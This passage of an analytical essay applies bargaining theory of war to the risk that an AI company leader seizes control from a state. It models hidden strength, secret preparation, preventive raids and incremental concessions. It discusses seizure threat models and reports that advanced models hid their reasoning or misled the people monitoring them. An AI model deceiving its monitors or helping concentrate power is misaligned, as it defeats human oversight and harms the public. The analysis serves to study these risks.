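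Both sides may have reason to make such an agreement early. In the example with even odds, they need 200 units between them to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. If they wait for a test that will show that one side, they don't yet know which, has a 90% chance of winning, they will then need about 3,984 units between them, and the surplus will be only 6,016. Forethought shows that, in this model, two sides that agree on the odds can never expect the surplus to grow by waiting. The stronger side may still be tempted to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a little more to settle now. This assumes that both would keep the agreement after learning who was ahead.

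### Whose costs count

Fearon set aside wars whose burdens fall on people other than the leaders who order them, but this possibility could matter a great deal here. The economists Jackson and Morelli (2007) studied such leaders in *Political Bias and War*. They define political bias as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader who would receive 30% of the gains and bear 10% of the losses has a bias of 3. The bias can also be below 1, for instance when a politician would lose office after a defeat but gain little from a victory.

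Jackson and Morelli find that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if one country can pay the other and both will keep the agreement. A strong bias can make such a deal impossible. In one example, two countries each have 100 units of wealth and an even chance of winning. A war costs each country 10 units, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war, which is just enough to satisfy an opponent whose bias is 3. By the same calculation, an opponent with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, so the two countries would fight.

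The missing 2.5 units could in principle come from the aggressive leader's own citizens. They would have reason to contribute because they would also lose from the war, but in the model only the two leaders bargain. If a lab leader instead faces everyone with the power to resist, including the state and the company's own staff, then the people who would suffer much of the harm from a seizure could also make an offer to prevent it.

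Suppose the leader in the earlier example, who had a 30% chance of success, could push all the personal costs onto the other side. Then c_L would fall from 0.1 to 0 and c_S would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The bargaining range, which ran from 0.2 to 0.5, would now run from 0.3 to 0.6. The leader could demand more, but the range would stay the same width. It would narrow only if the costs fell on people neither side took into account, such as foreigners or future generations.

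For the range to disappear, the leader must get something from winning that a peaceful share cannot provide. Suppose that ruling alone gives the leader an additional pleasure r, measured as a share of the prize. The leader then expects p(1 + r) − c_L from a seizure, while the most that the other side will concede is still p + c_S. No deal is possible if

p × r > c_L + c_S.

In the original example, this requires r to be greater than 1, which means the leader would have to value sole rule more than twice as much as the whole prize without the pleasure of ruling alone. If the chance of success were 60%, r would have to exceed only 0.5. Even a leader who bore no costs would have to enjoy ruling alone enough to outweigh the other side's costs. A strong desire to answer to nobody could therefore rule out a deal, but selfishness and good odds alone could not.

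Some evidence suggests that politicians' personal stakes affect their decisions about war. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller) compares members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. Having a son reduced votes for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, and support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Voting for a draft is very different from attempting a coup, but the result suggests that people in power give less weight to other families' losses than to their own.

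Jackson and Morelli also explain why a group might choose a biased leader on purpose. An aggressive leader can extract payments from a rival that wants to avoid war, which may benefit the leader's whole country. Shareholders might similarly profit from a chief executive whom the government considered dangerous. But this is a serious risk, because if both sides choose aggressive leaders, there may be no payment large enough to prevent a fight.

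### Surrender without a fight

The theory is about whether the two sides fight, and a peaceful result can still be terrible for one of them. Suppose the leader's chance of success rises to 95% while the costs remain 0.1 and 0.2. The leader will accept no less than 0.85 of the prize. The other side can expect 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 from fighting, which is worse than giving up everything. If the leader demands the whole prize and refuses to negotiate, the other side's best response is to hand it over.

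The same thing can happen whenever c_S is greater than 1 − p, because the other side would then lose more by resisting than its chance of winning is worth. The handover counts as a settlement in the model, but most people would call it a successful coup, and consent under such a threat is not consent in the ordinary sense. A bargaining range therefore gives the other side a reason to avoid a fight, but it does not guarantee a fair share or a free society.

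Caution makes the weaker side's position even worse. In Forethought's example, a side with a 99% chance of winning would demand about 91% of the resources, and its opponent would accept about 0.01%. Both sides would accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Someone who wanted power to remain widely shared would have to secure an agreement before the odds moved outside that range.

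If one side is strong enough, there may be nothing to negotiate about. Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AI systems of roughly human power and says it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, it loses less by fighting. A leader who was certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting would have a reservation level of 1, and so would accept nothing less than the whole prize.

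That would take an extraordinary amount of power. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that could win with few losses, almost no risk, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy anything. Even a side sure to lose could keep some bargaining power if it could damage the prize. They suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. If the state could reliably destroy a fifth of the prize before it fell, a leader certain of victory would still do better by accepting any deal worth more than 0.8 of the prize.

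An unbeatable ruler might also leave people something for purely selfish reasons. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, compares a superintelligent AI to a bandit who settles down and becomes a king. The king lets people keep some of what they make because they would produce less if they expected to lose it all. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee to a rival, and the AI does not care about the future.

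This argument is less reassuring about a company leader whose AI can do all the work. Thompson's king needs the people because their labour makes him richer. If machines produced everything the leader wanted, people could not gain much by threatening to stop working. They might still be able to move to a country the leader did not control, but otherwise what they received would depend mostly on how much the leader cared about them.

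## When would hidden information lead a leader to seize control?

In most of the examples so far, both sides knew how likely a seizure was to succeed, but a real state would have to guess. It might know that a company had an advanced AI system without knowing whether that system could shut down a power grid, or whether the company's leader had allies inside the army.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain a fight, since both sides would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they may still withhold information because each side wants a good deal as well as peace. A weak party can get better terms by pretending to be strong, while a strong party may prefer to hide its strength so that its opponent can't prepare for it.

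### Betting that the leader is weak

Suppose the leader is either strong, with a 60% chance of success, or weak, with a 10% chance. Whatever the outcome, an attempt would lose the leader 0.05 of the prize and the other side 0.1. To accept a deal instead, a strong leader therefore needs at least 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 of the prize, and a weak leader needs at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The leader knows which kind they are, but the other side knows only the probability q that the leader is strong, and it can make one final offer. (Earlier, q stood for the leader's current share.)

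Only two offers make sense. An offer of 0.55 satisfies both kinds of leader, and an offer of 0.05 satisfies only a weak one. Anything in between gives a weak leader more than necessary and still leaves a strong leader preferring to fight. The other side can expect the following:

| Offer to the leader | Other side's result if the leader is weak | Other side's result if the leader is strong |
|---|---:|---:|
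| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30, after a fight |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The low offer is therefore worth

(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.3 = 0.95 − 0.65q,

which is more than 0.45 whenever q is below about 0.77. If the leader is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 0.625 to the other side. It does better on average by making that offer, even though there is then a 50% chance that the leader will attempt a seizure and a 30% chance that the attempt will succeed.

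Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A larger offer is more likely to prevent a fight but leaves less for the side making it. In the example, the low offer saves the other side 0.5 if the leader is weak and loses it 0.15, the total cost of fighting, if the leader is strong. The other side would be more careful if fighting cost more. If resisting cost it 0.45 instead of 0.1, it would make the low offer only when q was below 0.5.

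A risk-averse state would also make the low offer in fewer cases. If it valued each share by its square root, as in the earlier example, it would make that offer only when q was below about 0.45. That is still a large risk of a coup for a government to accept. But a government might not realise that it was making an offer. It might go on taxing and regulating the company as usual, which to a secretly strong leader would amount to the low offer.

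### Why a warning may not help

A leader can't prove they are strong just by saying so. If the other side gave 0.55 to anyone who claimed to be strong, a weak leader would make the same claim and gain 0.5 by lying. Economists call statements like this, which don't directly affect either side's payoff, cheap talk. Fearon shows that in a model like this one, cheap talk doesn't change the offer or the risk of war, as long as the side making the offer doesn't choose at random.

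This helps explain why Germany learned so little from Russia's warnings in 1914. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would have reason to say such things whether or not it meant them.

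Germany was also hiding how firmly it supported Austria, because Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. According to Fearon, this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

Statements from the head of an AI company could be just as hard to interpret. He or she may want investors to think the company's AI is extraordinary and regulators to think it is under control. A government that heard both messages would have good reason to discount them.

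Actions can be more convincing if a weaker party would not want to take them. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. Some of these work because they risk war, which a party that is ready to fight has less reason to fear. A lab leader might similarly black out a city for an hour to show what the company's AI could do. But this would be a serious crime, and it would give investigators a chance to find out how the leader had done it.

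*Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) examines public commitments more closely. If a strong leader publicly vows to accept no less than 0.6, and the other side believes the vow and concedes 0.6, a weak leader will make the same vow. To prevent this, the strong leader has to demand more than 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which the other side would refuse even if it were sure that the leader was strong. A weak leader gains nothing by copying a vow that leads to a fight. A strong leader can therefore use a public vow to prove their strength, but only by making a deal impossible.

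Tarar and Leventoğlu also find that a more moderate vow can prevent a fight without revealing anything. If both kinds of leader vowed to accept no less than 0.3, the other side would have to raise its low offer from 0.05 to 0.3. The low offer would then save it much less compared with offering 0.55, and would be worth the risk only if q were below about 0.63 instead of 0.77. A company leader could hardly vow to overthrow the government, but could promise shareholders never to give up control of the company's AI.

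### Why proof may be worse than silence

Even if the leader could prove their strength, doing so might destroy it. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade.

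Most historians who have studied the Russo-Japanese War closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to do the same. The two governments exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria during 1903, but the tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct this mistake by announcing that its army was good, since Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Japan also could not explain how it planned to win, because Russia could then have prepared for the attack.

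The case does not exactly fit a theory of perfectly rational leaders. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Nish thought Japanese secrecy might have contributed to this contempt, but some of it may have been prejudice, which better information would not necessarily have removed.

A leader planning to seize control has an even stronger reason to keep quiet than the Japanese cabinet had with Russia, because a government can arrest the head of a company. If the leader produced evidence of a workable plan, the police could detain them the same day, disconnect the company's data centres and search for accomplices. The leader's chance of success might fall from 60% to almost nothing.

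The model sets a limit on how much of that chance a leader can lose by revealing the plan and still benefit. If the leader can name the terms, they can reveal the plan and demand their new chance of success plus 0.1, which is the other side's cost of fighting. If they act on the plan in secret, they can expect 0.55. They therefore do better by revealing it only if their chance stays above 45%, a drop of less than 15 percentage points. In general, the limit equals the total cost of fighting. If the other side names the terms, the leader never benefits from revealing the plan, because the other side will offer only what a fight would then be worth to the leader.

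A leader in this position can't use the threat in negotiations. The state may therefore offer too little, even though it would have offered much more if it had known how strong the leader was. The seizure may be the first clear evidence of that strength.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that soldiers and leaders have often found believable ways to reveal what they can do without losing much by it. In 1887, during difficult negotiations, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria. The document was hard to dismiss as a bluff, and Austria could be just as useful an ally once Russia knew about it.

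Whether a lab leader could do the same depends on where their strength comes from. A company can show that its AI is exceptionally good at mathematics by publishing a proof, without making the AI any worse at it. But a hidden instruction in the army's software loses its value once the army knows to look for it. Since a small group would probably need surprise to overcome a state, the leader's most dangerous advantages are likely to be ones they cannot safely reveal.

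### Creating uncertainty on purpose

The two sides may also create uncertainty where there was none. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies two states that start with no private information and each decide how much to invest in their military before they negotiate. Meirowitz and Sartori find that each state has reason to keep the other unsure of how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war. They use this to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

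The same thing can happen in the lab-leader example. Suppose the leader starts out weak, and both sides know it. The leader can give up 0.1 to secretly prepare for a seizure, which raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%. If the other side always offered 0.05, the leader would prepare and fight, for an expected 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. If the other side always offered 0.55, the leader would accept without preparing. But the other side would then be giving 0.55 to a leader who would have settled for 0.05.

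As a result, each side has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the leader prepares about 77% of the time, and the other side makes the generous offer 80% of the time. A seizure attempt occurs when a leader who has prepared receives the low offer, which happens about 0.77 × 0.2, or 15%, of the time. Real leaders probably don't choose at random, but the percentages can also represent how unsure each side is about what the other will do.

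Making preparation more costly can increase this risk. If it cost the leader 0.3 instead of 0.1, the other side would need to make the generous offer only 40% of the time to keep the leader from always preparing. The leader would still prepare 77% of the time, so the chance of a seizure attempt would rise to about 46%. The leader would stop preparing entirely only if it cost more than 0.5. In later work with colleagues on outside intervention in conflicts, Meirowitz and Morelli likewise find that raising the cost of arming can make destructive wars more likely. They also find that conflict becomes more likely if outsiders make war less destructive in all cases. In the example, if resistance cost the other side nothing, the chance of an attempt would rise from 15% to about 18%.

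Secret preparation also endangers innocent companies. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that if states can see each other's military investments perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters large and rapid build-ups, and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength once it is too late to prevent. Its opponents know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. A government might similarly raid a company that was planning nothing, because an innocent company and a dangerous one could look the same from outside.

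### What outsiders can see

By late 2026, people outside the leading AI companies had good reason to think that those companies' best systems were much stronger than their public ones. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

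Some evidence of the gap was public. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders can learn from such a proof that a company has a very capable model, but they learn much less about whether the model could help someone defeat a police force or take control of a government.

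Even the companies may not know how well their systems would perform in a seizure. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. If neither the leader nor the state knows how well a system would perform, they can still reach a deal. The danger arises when the leader has seen test results that the state has not, or overestimates how much they have learned from them.

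Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but were very uncertain about this.

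The public could see only part of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on anything redacted. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

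A developer's public and private accounts of its progress can differ in important ways. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

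None of this suggests that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI is planning a seizure, and the speed of research is not p. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is ordinary for a company with competitors. But because honest companies have good reasons for secrecy, a dishonest leader could keep the same secrets without attracting suspicion.

Even partial disclosure can change what outsiders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. A state that also came to expect it sooner might make the leaders of AI companies a better offer or supervise them more closely.

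### Would disclosure lower the risk?

If the leader could prove their strength safely, the information might not stay hidden. A strong leader would provide proof to get a better offer, and the other side would conclude that anyone who stayed silent was weak. Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses an example adapted from earlier work on war to show how unravelling can fail.

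One country does not know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival could let inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is poorly defended. Without that knowledge, the first country would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one. A strong rival therefore refuses the inspection. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong rival goes to war rather than accept it.

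In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side commits to reveal its secrets and carry out an agreed deal only if the other has made a matching commitment. Otherwise, it keeps its secrets and punishes the other side. They prove that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the other punished it, including every such outcome that wastes nothing.

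If each side waits for the other to commit first, they could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how computer programs could avoid this by simulating each other and cooperating unconditionally with some small probability. Showing a program to the other side could also give away the secrets inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other but report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

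DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an ideal standard, since neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could make such commitments. Their theorem also shows that a good outcome is possible, but not that the two sides will choose it. In the more recent *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni leaves out private information, arguing that it probably does not change which measures against conflict are most promising. Two AI systems in that model can still fail to agree, for example because one has committed to demanding 50% of a resource and the other 70%.

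In the example of the two countries, the rival can safely let inspectors report that its army is strong, as long as they don't reveal where it is poorly defended. A lab leader couldn't safely do the same, because a certificate saying they had a 60% chance of overthrowing the government would itself be a reason to arrest them. The state would have to promise in advance to reward anyone who received such a certificate and not to interfere with their plans, a promise that few governments would make and few leaders would believe.

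Compulsory inspection could also reduce the danger by making the leader weaker. If inspectors found and removed the hidden instruction in the army's software, a strong leader's chance of success might fall to 10%, and the leader would then accept an offer of 0.05. Because a strong leader would lose heavily from inspection and never volunteer for it, the state would have to begin inspections while it could still enforce them.

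But imperfect inspections can make seizure attempts more common. Suppose the other side is 90% sure that the leader is strong. It will offer 0.55, and nobody will fight. Now suppose inspectors can find and disarm two-thirds of strong leaders. If they find nothing, the chance that the leader is strong falls from 90% to 75%, which is just low enough for the other side to risk offering 0.05. The overall chance of a seizure attempt rises from zero to 30%. The other side is still better off on average, because it no longer has to give more than half the prize to every leader. If it had started out thinking that strong and weak leaders were equally likely, it would have made the low offer even without inspections, and inspections would have cut the chance of an attempt from 50% to about 17%.

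All these calculations assume that the two sides would settle if they knew everything. Powell objects, drawing on Britain's dealings with Hitler, that some pairs would not. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany. A state that similarly offered an ambitious leader more and more influence might find that nothing it was willing to give would be enough, and by then the leader would have more influence to use against it.

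Powell also doubts that hidden information can explain long wars. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, the fighters usually understand each other's strength and determination well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. This objection matters less for a seizure that would be over in days, since the two sides would have little time to learn from the fighting. But it suggests that two sides can understand each other well and still be unable to make peace, for instance because neither trusts the other to keep its word.

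## When would distrust of a future deal lead a leader to seize control?

Suppose the lab leader and the state know each other's strength exactly and can see a division that both prefer to a fight. The deal could still fail because of a commitment problem, which arises when one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and nobody could stop them.

The lack of an enforcer does not create such a problem by itself. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, study a game in which one country makes a demand, the other accepts it or fights, and the first can then withdraw the accepted demand and ask for more. They find that the first country has no reason to ask for more, even though accepting is a sign of weakness. In the earlier example, the state offered the leader 0.05 of the prize, which only a weak leader would accept. If the leader accepts,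 the state learns that the leader is weak, but 0.05 was already the least that a weak leader would take, so offering less would only start a fight.

The state would want to break its promise only if something changed after the two sides agreed. The most important possible change is in who would win a fight between them.

### When today's odds will not last

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two sides divide new benefits each period, such as a year's profits from AI and a say over its use that year. The rising side's chance of winning a fight is p_1 in the first period and a higher figure, p_2, in every later period. In each period the rising side proposes a division, and the declining side accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes all the benefits from then on.

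Both sides value later benefits less than earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefits next period. If δ is 0.9 and each period's benefits count as 1, the whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. The damage a fight would do to the declining side is c, measured in the same units, so in this example c = 1 is a tenth of the prize.

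From the second period on, the rising side will leave its opponent just enough to prevent a fight, which is 1 − p_2 − c(1 − δ) per period. In the first period, the most it can do to keep the peace is to hand over everything, which is worth 1. The declining side can therefore expect

(1 − p_1)/(1 − δ) − c

from fighting now, and at most

1 + δ[1 − p_2 − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

from waiting. Fighting is better when

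δp_2 − p_1 > c(1 − δ)².

The declining side will fight if it is about to lose a lot of strength and fighting would do it little harm by comparison. This condition applies only if the later settlement leaves the declining side something. If p_2 + c(1 − δ) is more than 1, the rising side can take everything from the second period on, so waiting is worth at most 1 to the declining side.

The declining side in this model fights because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later. It doesn't have to fear an attack, and neither side misjudges the odds or wants a fight for its own sake. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much more of the world's oil, it could have driven a much harder bargain. The rising side might sincerely want to promise restraint, but once it was stronger it would gain by asking for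 more. The declining side can't commit itself either. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall.

### Stopping a company before it grows too strong

The declining side could be the state. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the state would lose 2 by fighting, and the leader has a 5% chance of seizing control now but will have a 60% chance in a year. If the state moves against the company now, it expects 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5. If it waits, the leader will be able to demand 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of each year's benefits. The state would then get at most this year's benefits, worth 1, plus a fifth of the remaining 9, for a total of 2.8. The state does better by raiding the company now, even if the leader has no plan to overthrow anyone and the state knows it.

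The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its success might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia had reason to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that fear of a stronger Russia was enough to cause the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear did make them more willing to risk war. A government worried about an AI company might likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid, even if it never decided to raid the company.

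The rising side can sometimes protect itself by limiting its own strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a subtler method, in which a rising power keeps a trade barrier that makes the disputed market less valuable. In their model, the rising power will remove the barrier once it is strong if peace holds. A trade war would make the barrier permanent, so an attacker would win a less valuable market. They argue that barriers between the United States and China helped prevent a trade war in this way before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

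An AI company might be a less attractive target for a raid if it depends on researchers who would resign afterward. Automating their jobs could make the company more productive, but it would also give a raider more to gain.

### A leader about to lose the lead

The leader could also be the declining side. Suppose a seizure has a 30% chance of success today, because the company has AI that nobody else can match, but will have only a 5% chance next year, when the state and rival companies have caught up. The state is then the rising side, and its chance of winning goes from 70% to 95%. As before, δ is 0.9 and the whole prize is worth 10.

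Seizing control now gives the leader a 30% chance at a prize worth 10, so it is worth 3 minus the cost of the attempt. Next year the chance will be only 5%, worth 0.5. If an attempt would cost more than that, the leader will have no credible threat left, and the state will be able to give them nothing. Waiting is then worth at most 1, the whole of this year's benefits, so the leader does better by seizing control now at any cost below 2, or a fifth of the prize.

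Applying the general condition without its limit gives a badly wrong answer here, because it lets the leader's later share fall below zero and so makes waiting look far worse than it is. The condition gives 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.155, and dividing by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 implies that the leader would seize control at any cost up to 15.5, which is more than the prize is worth. (Liu and Wen write the condition in terms of the declining side's own odds, here 0.3 and 0.05, which gives the same figure.)

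An enforceable 30% share would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the leader, without a fight. The state would keep 7, more than it could expect from fighting. Both would accept this deal if they could rely on it, but next year the state could cut the leader's share to nothing, and the leader would be too weak to stop it.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose seizing control now is worth 2 to the leader, after subtracting 1 for the losses an attempt would cause them. If the leader's chance fell to 5% in five equal yearly steps, the state could prevent an attempt by giving the leader 65% of this year's benefits, then 60%, 55% and 50% in the next three years, and nothing after that. Each year's share makes up for the strength the leader loses that year. Together the shares are worth 2 today, as much as a seizure, and the leader never has to rely on a promise that the state would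 later want to break. If the whole fall happened in one year, the leader would wait only if their chance stayed above about 21%.

Paying the leader immediately would also solve the problem, as long as the leader could not take the money and seize control anyway. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) shows that if the sides know each other's strength and can transfer as much as they like today, they will avoid war even when nobody can enforce promises. War becomes possible when a side cannot hand over enough at once. Borrowing may not help, because lenders know nobody can force a sovereign state to repay.

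Real governments borrow enormous sums, so a state could probably afford to make one person very rich. It would struggle more if the leader wanted a lasting say over AI, which it cannot deliver in a single payment, or if most of the prize lay far in the future. If this year's benefits were a tenth as large as those of each later year, waiting would be worth at most 0.1, while a 30% chance of the whole prize would be worth 0.3 × 9.1 = 2.73. Transformative AI might well fit this pattern in its early years, when the company earned little compared with what it expected to earn later.

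### The advantage of striking first

The odds can also depend on who moves first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

Suppose a surprise seizure has a 50% chance of success, but only a 5% chance if the authorities first arrest accomplices and cut off the company's data centres. A fight costs the leader 0.1 of the prize and the state 0.2. The leader will refrain from a surprise attack only for a share of at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The state will refrain from a raid only if the leader's share is at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so no division of the prize will keep both sides from attacking.

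No peaceful deal is self-enforcing whenever the gap between the leader's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if the state does, here 0.45, is larger than the combined costs of fighting, here 0.3. The two sides could still name a deal that both preferred to an open fight. If the leader had a 30% chance of winning when both sides moved at once, for instance, both would prefer a division that gave the leader 0.3. But the leader could expect 0.4 from a surprise attack, and the state could expect 0.75 from a raid instead of 0.7 from the deal.

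Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, but they had stayed at peace with the same weapons until that July, and worries about who would strike first arose only late in the crisis. He thinks these advantages mainly make other problems worse by narrowing the bargaining range. If the leader's chances of success were 35% with surprise and 15% without it, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.35, a third of its usual width, and a modest disagreement about the odds could eliminate it.

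The years of peace before 1914 are less reassuring about AI, because a new system could create a first-strike advantage within a few months. But an advantage in attacking is not always destabilising. For example, if a new weapon made both total victory and total defeat more likely, two cautious sides might become more willing to settle.

### Concessions that add power

In all these cases, the two sides bargain over benefits that don't affect who would win a struggle for control. But a leader might also ask for things that would affect it, such as computing power, access to government networks and authority over AI policy. These are valuable in themselves, but they could also help the leader demand more later.

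Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin asked it for tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they did not trust him to stop there. Their refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides had wanted to avoid.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) finds that it can make sense for a side to make concessions that weaken its future bargaining position. In the paper's model, one side makes a new demand in each period, and its chance of winning a fight depends on how much it already holds. As long as a small concession changes the odds only slightly, some demand is always too small to be worth fighting over. The stronger bargainer therefore takes the prize through a series of small demands, called "salami tactics", and no war occurs.

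In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals the share it holds. If the leader makes the demands, they can take a further c(1 − δ)² of the prize in each period, where c is now the state's cost of fighting. With c = 2 and δ = 0.9, this is 2% of the whole prize a year. A leader who started with 30% would have everything after 35 years without fighting.

The slicing can also stop partway. If a side with few resources can still defend itself well, the two sides tend towards a stable and roughly equal division. If a small advantage in resources greatly improves the odds, the larger side gradually takes everything from the smaller one. It is unclear which case applies to computing power. A company with 60% of the world's advanced chips might have only slightly better odds than one with 50%, or it might be almost certain to win.

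A fight becomes possible when a concession would sharply raise the other side's chance of winning, as giving up a mountain pass might. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of success and a share of 0.15, but would need 0.2 to prefer peace. The state is willing to give up another 0.05, but the only thing it can offer is control of the army's AI systems, which would raise the leader's chance to 60% and let them demand 0.8 from next year on. The state would get 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.6 by conceding, compared with 7 − 2 = 5 from a fight, so it will refuse, and the leader will attempt a seizure.

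Powell shows that how much a side's chance of winning must jump to cause a fight depends on who sets the terms of the deal. If the dissatisfied side sets them, even a small jump can lead to war between very patient opponents. If its opponent sets them, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

A concession can also make a leader less dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström point out that someone who has already received a lot has more to lose from a failed attack and less to gain from a successful one. Shares in the company's future profits might therefore be safer to offer than chips or military access, although a leader could spend the profits on chips.

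### Large and rapid shifts

Powell argues that these three problems have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive war, power shifts because one side is growing faster than the other. When there is a first-strike advantage, a side that keeps negotiating shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. When concessions add to the power of the side that receives them, the deal causes the shift.

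Under his general condition, peace is impossible if the value that the rising side can secure by fighting is about to increase by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose again that the leader's chance of winning is about to fall from 30% to 5%, and that in a fight the leader would lose 0.5 and the state 1, whoever wins. The state, which is the rising side, can secure 7 − 1 = 6 by fighting now and 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 by fighting next year, which is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 today. The increase is 1.65, while the surplus is only 1.5, so the two sides will fight.

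If both costs were twice as large, the increase would be 1.75 and the surplus 3, so peace would be possible, but it would depend on who set next year's terms. In Fearon's model the rising side, here the state, sets them. It would leave the leader nothing, so the leader would seize control now. But if the leader could still set the terms next year, they could demand up to 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 of each year's benefits. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, compared with 2 for a seizure. A weakened leader who kept some bargaining power, perhaps through a seat on the body that governs AI, would therefore have much less reason to seize control.

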